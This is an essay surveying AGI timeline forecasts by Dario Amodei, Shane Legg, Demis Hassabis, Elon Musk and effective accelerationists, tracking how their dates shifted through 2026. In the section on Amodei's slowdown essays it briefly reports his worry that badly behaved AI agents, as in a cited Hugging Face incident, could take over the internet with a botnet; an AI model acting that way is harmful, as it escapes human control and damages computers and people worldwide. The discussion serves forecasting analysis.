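In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defined powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. The model can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and do it better than the most capable people in the world. It can work alone on one task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

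This already goes well beyond matching people at most cognitive work, and Amodei also sets requirements for the number of copies and their speed. The computers that trained the model must be able to run millions of copies of it, which can work separately or together, each roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the 2026 essay he asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. A company with a clever enough model would therefore still lack powerful AI if it could not run enough copies. Amodei expected the computing clusters of about 2027 to be big enough.

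Sources use different names for the "powerful AI" in Amodei's October 2024 forecast. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* says some might call it AGI, while Fast Company (2024) and Lockwood, who keeps an online list of such predictions, call it superintelligence. Anyone who looks up Amodei's dates for AGI and superintelligence may therefore find the same forecast twice.

### Why Amodei expects it soon

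Amodei's argument rests mainly on a trend. In a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that still works at very large scale, and methods for keeping the calculations stable. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had since seen little evidence against the hypothesis.

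In November 2024, Amodei said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that models had gone from high-school to undergraduate level in a year and were starting to reach PhD level. He extended that trend to get a date of 2026 or 2027. He said several things could break the trend, including a shortage of data, a shortage of chips and a geopolitical crisis. School levels are a loose measure, because a model can answer exam questions at PhD level long before it can do the job of someone with a PhD.

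Companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for success at practice tasks, and Amodei sees the same steady improvement there. Patel, drawing on the views of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, objected that if models could learn as people do, companies would not need to build special practice environments to teach them Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised poorly to other kinds of text, and that GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the web. He expects broader practice tasks to have the same effect. He admitted that models need far more examples than people do, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

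Patel's other objection was that language models don't learn on the job. He said his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, but a model that picks clips at a standard of seven out of ten stays at seven. Amodei replied that a model can already take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that this might be enough. If not, he thought there was a good chance that researchers would solve learning on the job within a year or two.

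Patel then pointed out that a couple of years earlier, hardly anyone had been talking about learning on the job as the missing ability. People noticed it only after models had overcome more obvious weaknesses, so there may be other gaps that nobody has noticed yet. Amodei thinks the field's history supports him, because researchers have often announced barriers that disappeared as models grew. Unnoticed gaps seem to be the main weakness in arguing from smooth curves. The curves show progress only on abilities that somebody has thought to measure, so they could keep rising on schedule while powerful AI arrived late.

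Amodei was 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years. He thought 95% was about as high as anyone could go, given the chance of turmoil at several companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He gave another 5% to the chance that AI would not master tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch that powerful AI would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", but called this "more like a 50/50 thing". That puts his median somewhere between early 2028 and early 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a later date when the two appeared together at Davos.

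He also denied that AGI had already arrived. He told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know about it.

### When the economy would notice

Amodei gives separate dates for the technology and for its effects. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says AI could be more capable than everyone in one to two years but take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after powerful AI, or conceivably five, though he doubted it would take that long. He found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. Robotics might take a year or two longer than other work.

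Amodei bases this on what he sees among Anthropic's customers. The company's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. That is extremely fast, but large businesses still have to get new software past their lawyers and security teams and explain it to thousands of employees.

Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when a model isn't good enough. He argued that companies hire new employees all the time, and an AI should be easier to take on because it can read all of a company's files in minutes. He also asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it expected a country of geniuses so soon.

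Amodei answered that buying too much computing could bankrupt Anthropic. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order them before it knows its revenue. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if the company committed to $1 trillion a year of computing, it would fail if it earned only $800 billion or if the growth came a year late.

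Patel thought this caution would also suit someone who expected trillions in revenue to be ten years away. Amodei seems to have the stronger argument, because someone who gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving within three years still has good reason not to risk the company on it. Anthropic's spending is therefore weak evidence that Amodei doubts his own dates, though it does show that the company is not relying on the earliest of them.

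### Does the date keep receding?

Amodei said "two or three years" in August 2023 and again in January 2025, and still said "one to two" in 2026. To a sceptic, the predicted date seems to move back as fast as time passes.

The 2023 statement is weak evidence for that charge because it concerned a much easier milestone. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei compared the future system to "a generally well-educated human", and the test was an hour of conversation. In February 2026, Patel told Amodei that this prediction had been right. Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had assumed that a machine able to pass the test could also automate large parts of white-collar work.

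The charge is stronger if it covers only powerful AI. In October 2024 Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, and presented this as what he had said in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Repeating the interval moved its end from October 2026 to January 2028, fifteen months later. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which moved the date another five months later.

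Amodei's dates for powerful AI have therefore slipped by more than a year, and the trend he relies on has taken longer to get there than his earliest dates suggested. A slip of that size does not mean his forecast failed, because his 2024 essay warned that the wait could be much longer, and he told Patel that he would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two.

Anthropic and Amodei have since restated the claim in his 2024 essay more firmly. In March 2025 Anthropic cited the essay in support of the words "we expect". In February 2026 Amodei summarised it as "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he again called it a hunch.

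### The forecast about 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The 90% forecast was among his shortest-term and easiest to check, but people still disagree about whether it came true.

Some critics call the prediction plainly wrong. In November 2025 Redwood Research concluded that it had not come true, though the situation was complicated. AI was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's staff added to its shared codebase, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. Two months later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers.

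Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was wrong for the world as a whole, but it seems to have come true at Anthropic, probably a few months late. His defence depends on reading "90% of the code" as "90% of the code at some companies", a limit he did not make clear at the time.

He has a better case when he complains that people misunderstood what the figure meant. Many took him to be predicting that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He describes a series of separate milestones:

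- AI writes 90% of the lines of code, and later all of them.
- AI does 90% of software engineers' present tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers, and later all of them.
- Companies need 90% fewer software engineers.

AI can write 90% of an engineer's code and make the engineer only about 1.4 times as fast. If writing code takes up 30% of the working day, and AI does nine-tenths of it without taking any of the engineer's time, the engineer saves 27% of the day. This is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in autumn 2025, that AI made them 20–40% faster. Patel made the same point with compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine. Compilers have written all of those instructions for decades without putting programmers out of work.

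### Anthropic's official date

Anthropic's official date of late 2026 or early 2027 comes from the blog post announcing its March 2025 recommendations to the US government. The submission itself made the weaker claim that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view, though Redwood Research cautions that many employees may not share it.

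Redwood Research tried to make the forecast testable. Its analysis treats "we expect" as a probability of about 50% and infers from Amodei's definition that powerful AI could do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as it would go with people;
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

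If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast will have failed. In November 2025 the analysis put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, although its author thought such systems would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

The author then worked backwards from March 2027 to work out what would have to happen before then. The sketch keeps the events of *AI 2027* in the same order but fits them into 60% of the time.

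| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | An engineering task that takes a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | One that takes two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | One that takes many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

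Estimates differ on whether progress has kept to this schedule. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, which would put the company ahead of schedule, but Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold speed-up at the leading companies would put them well behind.

Redwood Research doubted the forecast mainly because it required progress much faster than the trend. METR's data at the time suggested that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 16 hours. METR has since measured a faster trend. At roughly tenfold growth a year, that task length would rise from five hours in late 2025 to about 50 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood Research also doubted that AI would speed up AI research very much before it could do nearly all of the engineering. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against this view.

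Both developments make the 6% look too low in hindsight. But early 2027 still looks optimistic, since even Kokotajlo and Lifland's team, writing in November 2026, expected AI research to be automated in 2027 and disagreed about whether AGI would arrive before 2028.

Anthropic's employees seem to share their chief executive's general outlook. *The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reported that 91% of the staff who responded to a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly in how fast they expect it to improve. Employees know more about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join Anthropic. A Nobel-level discovery is a much weaker milestone than powerful AI, because it does not require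 a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, or millions of copies of it.

### Dates in the essays calling for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites as one reason a marked acceleration since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. In February he had told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier, and that the effect would keep growing. Lifland and his co-authors estimated 70% for October, based on METR's assessment. The figures come from different methods, but they support his prediction that the effect would grow quickly.

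Amodei gave the essay's most specific date when he worried that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is not a date for powerful AI, because such a group would need great skill at hacking but would not have to be better than Nobel Prize winners at biology or writing.

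Amodei also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024 he had speculated that medical advances on that scale could come within five to ten years after powerful AI arrived. If he still thinks the cures will take that long, the new wording implies that powerful AI is about to arrive, though he may have just left out the condition that powerful AI arrives first.

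Amodei's earlier dates will be harder to judge if governments and companies follow his advice to slow down. He hopes this could add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which would be enough to push powerful AI from 2027 into 2028 or 2029. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, so four such waits would add eight to twelve months.

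## Google DeepMind's leaders and Elon Musk

Shane Legg's date for AGI has hardly moved in more than twenty years, while Amodei's dates for powerful AI moved later by more than a year between 2024 and 2026. Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and became chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind when the company merged with the Google Brain team in 2023. Hassabis, the chief executive, has changed his date several times, though since 2025 mostly by a few years either way. Elon Musk has named three dates by which AI would be smarter than people, and the first two have passed.

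### Legg's 2028

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his prediction more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took it seriously enough to return to university for a doctorate in AI. He published the forecast, with a range, on his blog in 2009.

| When | Milestone | Legg's forecast |
|---|---|---|
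| December 2009 | Human-level AI | Around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of falling between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011, in an interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011, on his blog | Human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 |
| February 2022 | AGI | 50% by "around 2030-ish" |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
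| December 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

Legg's forecasts have varied a little more than their reputation suggests. On the company's podcast, excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he recalled always having favoured a date around 2030, and said that if AGI did not arrive within a decade, it might take three decades. He also moved the late end of his forecast considerably between 2009 and 2011, from about a 5% chance that AGI would arrive after 2036 to a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050.

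Legg's figures from December 2011 include a mean but no median. He described his forecast as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve and the dates have a long late tail. The median of a log-normal distribution lies roughly two-thirds of the way from the most likely year to the mean, so his was about 2027. He could give a mean because he assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene, and because a log-normal distribution leaves no chance that AGI never arrives.

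When Legg repeated his 2028 date in December 2025, he was being two or three years more optimistic than his old forecast implied. If the wait starts in 2010, the curve from that forecast gives AGI about a 44% chance of arriving before 2026. It did not arrive, and someone who had learned nothing else would have moved the median to late 2030. Either Legg thought progress had been faster than he expected, or his milestone had become easier. The milestone may have changed, since in 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term, and he began to define it carefully only later.

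### Why Legg expected the 2020s to matter

Legg explained his reasoning to Patel in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He had accepted Kurzweil's claim that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. As both grow, algorithms that can use them become more valuable, so researchers have more incentive to find them. Better algorithms then make the computing power and data more valuable, which attracts more investment.

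Legg got the date by extending the trends. If they continued, developers would be able to train a model during the 2020s on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he guessed that this would set off the advances that eventually led to AGI. By 2023 he thought the field had reached that first step.

This is a good argument for expecting the 2020s to be eventful, and Legg made it when few researchers agreed. It gives much less reason to expect AGI in 2028 rather than 2040, because it doesn't measure how far a model trained on a lifetime's data still is from AGI. Cotra at least tried to estimate how much computation AGI would need.

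In 2009 Legg doubted that computing power would hold AGI back. He expected machines capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, which was too optimistic. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and guessed that within ten years neural networks and related methods would be able to do roughly what the brain's cortex does. The blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic, and that computer scientists who assumed otherwise would keep making predictions that failed. GPT-3, which appeared about ten and a half years later, was the kind of algorithm Legg had been waiting for, one that improves with more data and computing power, though it did not settle what human intelligence is.

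In December 2011 he also made a shorter-term forecast, that an impressive "proto-AGI" would exist within eight years. This system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple problems, including new ones. No single system seems to have fitted that description by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, one model that could handle images, video games and physical actions, came close in 2022. If his forecast for AGI is too early by a similar amount, AGI will arrive in about 2030 or 2031.

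### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Legg gave his fullest definition in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have ever achieved, including what Einstein and Mozart did. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI, and Legg has tried several times to define it but isn't satisfied with any of his definitions.

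Legg proposes testing for minimal AGI in two stages. The AI first attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how well people typically do. If it fails any of them, it is not AGI. If it passes them all, a team of people gets a month or two to look for an ordinary cognitive task it can't do. The team may inspect the inside of the system. If they find nothing, Legg would say AGI has arrived for all practical purposes.

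Minimal AGI is harder to achieve than its name suggests. A system only has to match what people typically manage on each task, but it fails if it falls short on even one. If Toby Walsh is right that Astra would fail at something an eight-year-old can do, Astra is not minimal AGI, however many research problems it solves. A system could meet OpenAI's Charter definition, which concerns most economically valuable work, and still fail Legg's test.

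In December 2025 Legg told Fry that AI systems were still poor at continual learning, or learning on the job, and at reasoning about what they saw. A model might not work out whether a small blue car in the distance was really bigger than a red one nearby, and it had trouble counting the lines that met at one point in a diagram. Two years earlier he had told Patel that language models lacked episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He said that fixing this would probably take a new architecture, not just a larger model.

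He saw no fundamental obstacle to any of this, and guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. He also told Fry that he often finds that people who give much later dates than his agree with him about what will happen but use "AGI" to mean something else.

### Hassabis's dates

Hassabis has usually given a range, and has not always kept to the same one for long.

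| When | What Hassabis said | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Would not be very surprised by AGI in "the next decade or two" | 2032 to 2042 |
| Autumn 2024 | As soon as ten years | 2034 or after |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| 2025 | 50% by the end of the decade | Median around 2030 |
| 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Still about the same as the 50% forecast | Median around 2030 |
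| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, or a year either side |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's forecast changed most between autumn 2024 and January 2025, when his earliest date became about six years earlier. Since then his dates have varied around 2030. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his "five to ten years" forecast as pending, and it will stay open until 2035 even though Hassabis now expects AGI years before then.

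News reports in October 2026 presented Demis Hassabis's forecast of "two to three years" as a sharp acceleration. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report, called it his most urgent forecast so far. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved about fourteen months earlier, from mid-2030 to about April 2029, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer". But his forecast has barely changed since January 2025, when three to five years already meant 2028 to 2030. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, adds that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and that some cite longer ranges from two events at the start of 2026.

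Hassabis's remarks about what AGI will do can also sound like dates for its arrival. In June 2025 he said that it would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", which Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, called an extraordinary claim. Because Hassabis gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, his remark can apply only to the case in which things go well.

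### A stricter threshold, and what was missing

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. According to Kanchwala, he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 and must then work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Almost everyone would fail this test, so Hassabis's AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI.

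A system might fail the test for lack of text rather than lack of ability, because people had written far less by 1911 than today's models learn from. Passing would show that a system can do theoretical physics, but not that it is capable of the full range of human thinking. Still, the test measures the ability that Hassabis thinks matters most.

He named that ability at Davos in January 2026, where he defended a later date than Amodei's in a conversation that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast. He said AI could already solve existing problems and settle existing conjectures, but could not come up with the question, theory or hypothesis itself. He thought "one or two missing ingredients" might be needed. In 2022 he had listed similar signs that AGI was near: a truly original idea, a scientific theory that holds up, or an AI that chooses its own problem to solve.

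Hassabis also expected progress to be uneven. Coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers. A chemist may have to make a new compound and test it to find out whether it works, which takes time however clever the AI is. He was not sure that AI could improve itself without a person involved, but thought that progress could speed up if it did.

Later results do not clearly provide what Hassabis said was missing. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that he also runs, claimed that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of molecules binding to proteins. AlphaFold 3 is an earlier program that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. 澎湃新闻 treats Isomorphic's progress as one reason for his earlier date. This seems a weak reason, because the system answers questions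 that chemists have already asked, and Legg told Patel in 2023 that work like AlphaFold was not really feeding into AGI.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 99% on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant, because the player has to work out the aim of each game without instructions. Even so, a designer has given each game an aim to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company described AGI as close when it opened an institute in September 2026 to study the consequences. A month later, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that the company still had several technical limits to overcome.

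Hassabis may now expect full AGI sooner than Legg, who is famous for his early date. Legg expects full AGI between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, while Hassabis's latest range for a similar standard ends in late 2029. Legg's figures are ten months older, so he may also have changed his mind.

### Musk's moving date

Musk uses two milestones: AI that is smarter than any one human, and AI that is smarter than all humans together. He has given several dates for the first.

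| When | Smarter than any human | Smarter than all humans together | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Less than five years away, for AI "vastly smarter than humans" | | Expired in mid-2025 |
| April 2024 | By the end of 2025 | | Expired |
| January 2026 | Perhaps by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | Open |

Musk made the first of these forecasts to the New York Times, adding that things would become unstable or weird, not that everything would go wrong at once. This milestone is looser than the later ones because he did not say "any human". *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported his April 2024 forecast as an acceleration, so he had evidently favoured a later date at some point in between.

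AI Forecast Ledger counts Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 as missed, which seems right even though he did not say how to test it. In the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind's best mathematical system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. That was the minimum score for a gold medal, so every student who won gold did at least as well. In December, Legg was still listing things that ordinary people could do and AI could not.

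At Davos in January 2026, Musk moved the date again. He said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and that it would be "no later than next year". If no such AI exists by the end of 2026, his forecast could still come true in 2027. NDTV's headline, *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026), presented the earlier date as certain.

That deadline, the end of 2027, is no longer far from what some careful forecasters expect. Lifland and his co-authors see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Musk is much more certain than they are, but his two failed forecasts are a reason to discount his confidence.

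Musk's date for the second milestone has moved less, but the milestone's meaning is less clear. "Smarter than all of humanity collectively" might refer to total capacity, like Altman's claim about data centres, or to an AI that could outwit everyone on Earth working together, a far more demanding standard. On the first reading, the wait between Musk's two milestones depends mostly on how quickly companies can build and power more computers.

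Business Today (2026) quotes Musk as saying at Davos that "the limiting factor for AI is electrical power", and reports that he saw electricity as a bigger problem than the technology. A shortage of electricity could explain why AI had not arrived on his earlier schedule, but he described it as a constraint on the industry's growth, not as the reason he had been wrong. The explanation also fits poorly with his expectation, in the same conversation, that AI would surpass every individual human within two years.

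Musk's motives, like his record, are mixed. He founded xAI the same month he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause, so he belongs with both the safety camp and the lab leaders. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) presented his Davos forecast as another warning, but an xAI investor could have taken it as good news. Legg also belongs to both groups. He helped start the first company devoted to building AGI, led its work on AGI safety, and in 2011 called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

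## Effective accelerationists: Verdon, Andreessen and others

Effective accelerationists want AGI as soon as possible, but their best-known figures have said little about when they expect it. Guillaume Verdon, who announced the movement in 2022, gave no year for AGI in its founding text or in a nearly three-hour interview in 2023. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, declared in April 2026 that AGI had already arrived.

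| When | Who | Statement | Date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Verdon and bayeslord | e/acc aims to bring on the "technocapital singularity" | None |
| December 2023 | Verdon | Doubts that a singularity will happen at a single point in time | None |
| August 2025 | David Sacks | AGI is "overhyped" | None |
| April 2026 | Andreessen | "AGI is already here" | April 2026 or earlier |
| May 2026 | Andreessen | AI crossed the threshold about three months ago | About February 2026 |

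### The founding texts

Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn more of it into entropy. Living things do this, intelligence helps them do it better, and capitalism steers resources towards the companies that are best at it. They conclude that people should speed the process towards its "asymptotic limit", which they call the technocapital singularity. A curve never reaches its asymptote, so taken literally this singularity has no arrival date.

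An argument like this can support a prediction about the direction of change, but not about the year AGI would arrive. The same tendency has existed since life began about four billion years ago, and it is as compatible with AGI in 2227 as in 2027.

The text also argues that society is too chaotic for anyone to control from the top. In a Twitter conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), bayeslord extended this argument to long-range planning. He said that rules written for tomorrow or next week might work, but that rules for the next thousands or millions of years were "laughable". Most AGI forecasts look ahead by years or decades, so his remark does not discredit them.

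Accelerationists also have less use for dates than safety forecasters do, because they would want to speed up technological progress whether AGI was five years away or fifty. In the same conversation, Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", though he wasn't sure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He argued that the main problem since the 1970s had been too little change, and that the world needed more technology and economic growth. Verdon agreed that this was e/acc.

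### Why Verdon dislikes the term "AGI"

Verdon explained his objection to the term "AGI" on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He thinks it is self-centred to call human-level AI "general", because human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences. He had spent years on quantum machine learning, which tries to model physical systems that ordinary computers, and in his view brains, cannot represent efficiently. He compares giving up the human standard to discovering that the Earth is not the centre of the universe.

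The objection has some force. It would be hard to say whether a machine had reached human level if it could model molecules far better than any chemist but couldn't hold a conversation. But people have practical reasons to ask when AI will be able to do their jobs, however small a part of the space those jobs occupy. Verdon also relies on the idea of human-like AI. He expects the closest thing to a fully general system to combine a human-like AI, which acts as the scientist, with a physics-based AI in which it can test its ideas. His company, Extropic, designs hardware for AI of this kind. He could have given a date for such a system but did not.

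He prefers to measure progress by energy use, which he considers objective and hard to fake. He argues that happiness is a bad measure because people can game it, for example by scrolling through TikTok forever, and that money is a bad one because its value shifts. The movement therefore talks about climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, and a Type II civilisation uses the Sun's whole output.

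These milestones are much further off than most dates for AGI. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight delivers about 170,000 trillion to Earth, or 8,500 times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, humanity would reach Type I in about 460 years, and even at 10% a year it would take 95. Energy use is also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so engineers might reach human-level AI by making computers more efficient, with little effect on the world's total energy use.

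Fridman read Verdon a passage from an e/acc blog post that listed creating AGI as one of the movement's four goals, along with harnessing more energy, increasing population and economic growth, and spreading beyond the Earth. The passage called AGI "the single greatest force multiplier in human history" but set no deadline for it.

Fridman then asked Verdon how far away the singularity was. Verdon said he didn't know if he believed in one that happened at a single point in time. He expects a long exponential, in which success attracts more people and money, which bring more success.

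Verdon gives no date for AGI, it seems mainly because he doesn't think human-level ability is an important point on AI's growth curve. He also thinks the limits of physics prevent AI from growing to infinity on a definite date, which would require its doubling time to keep shrinking, as in one projection of METR's time horizon. He may be right, but this doesn't explain the missing AGI date, because exponential growth still reaches every finite level on a particular day. If AI had 1% of the ability that a job required and doubled its ability every year, it would be good enough in under seven years.

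Verdon also expected less to happen when AI reached human level. Many people who worry about AI think that such a system would soon work out how to build things atom by atom. Verdon, who had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, thought this would be much harder, because an AI needs data from nature or from an accurate simulation of it, and both are slow and expensive to get. Hassabis made a similar point about chemistry.

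Verdon refused to give Fridman a probability that AI would kill most people. He said that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, and that anyone who could predict one despite them would be very rich from trading shares. The same argument would count against giving a date for AGI, but uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range, as Lifland does when he puts his 10% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder more than forty years apart. Verdon was also willing to forecast a technology he knew well, saying he was optimistic about quantum computing over 10 to 15 years.

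A year later Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* introduced him as working to make sure AGI "arrives quickly" and stays beyond the control of any one company or government. The introduction gave no year for AGI's arrival, and "quickly" describes what he wants, not necessarily what he expects.

### Andreessen's move to "already here"

Andreessen argued for speed in two 2023 essays, "Why AI Will Save the World" and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The manifesto proposes raising everyone to "the energy consumption level we have" and then increasing it a thousandfold, according to Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*. It also proposes putting intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and driving "them both to infinity". Like Verdon, Andreessen sets no dates for these goals. At 2% growth a year, the thousandfold increase alone would take about 350 years.

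On 6 April 2026, about five months before OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced an "AGI era", he posted on X that "AGI is already here". He added that it was just not evenly distributed yet, adapting a line by the novelist William Gibson. On 8 April, he joked that AGI cost minus $9 million for eleven companies and an infinite amount for everybody else. In *AGI Is Here. Do You Have a Ticket?*, Feng interprets the joke as explaining that AGI existed but most people could not buy it.

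Analytics Drift's *Marc Andreessen Says AGI Is Already Here* argues that Andreessen treats a question about ability as one about access. Giving everyone access to the best system won't produce AGI if no system can do everything a person can. The article also criticizes him for not defining AGI. The best evidence it offers for his claim is that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a test of office computer tasks, compared with 72.4% for people, but it notes that beating an average person at one kind of work is far from general intelligence.

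The article's other objections concern Andreessen himself. His firm has hundreds of millions of dollars in AI companies, which gain if investors believe in AGI. In 2013 he also said people would feel "naked and lonely" without Google Glass, the computerised spectacles, and helped to start a fund for companies that made software for them. Google discontinued the product in 2015. This is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but one bad prediction about a gadget is weak evidence of whether AI had reached human level.

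Andreessen gave a more exact date on Joe Rogan's podcast, in an episode released in the third week of May 2026. He said that AI had crossed the threshold "about three months ago", which means around February (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). According to ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots*, he credited GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.3.

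The models Andreessen named don't fit the date. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), less than four weeks before the episode and more than two weeks after he first said that AGI was here. Google had released Gemini 3 the previous November. He was probably naming the current models from memory, and the mistake doesn't show that he was wrong about AGI. But he also said that several companies had reached the threshold at the same time, and models released five months apart are weak support for that.

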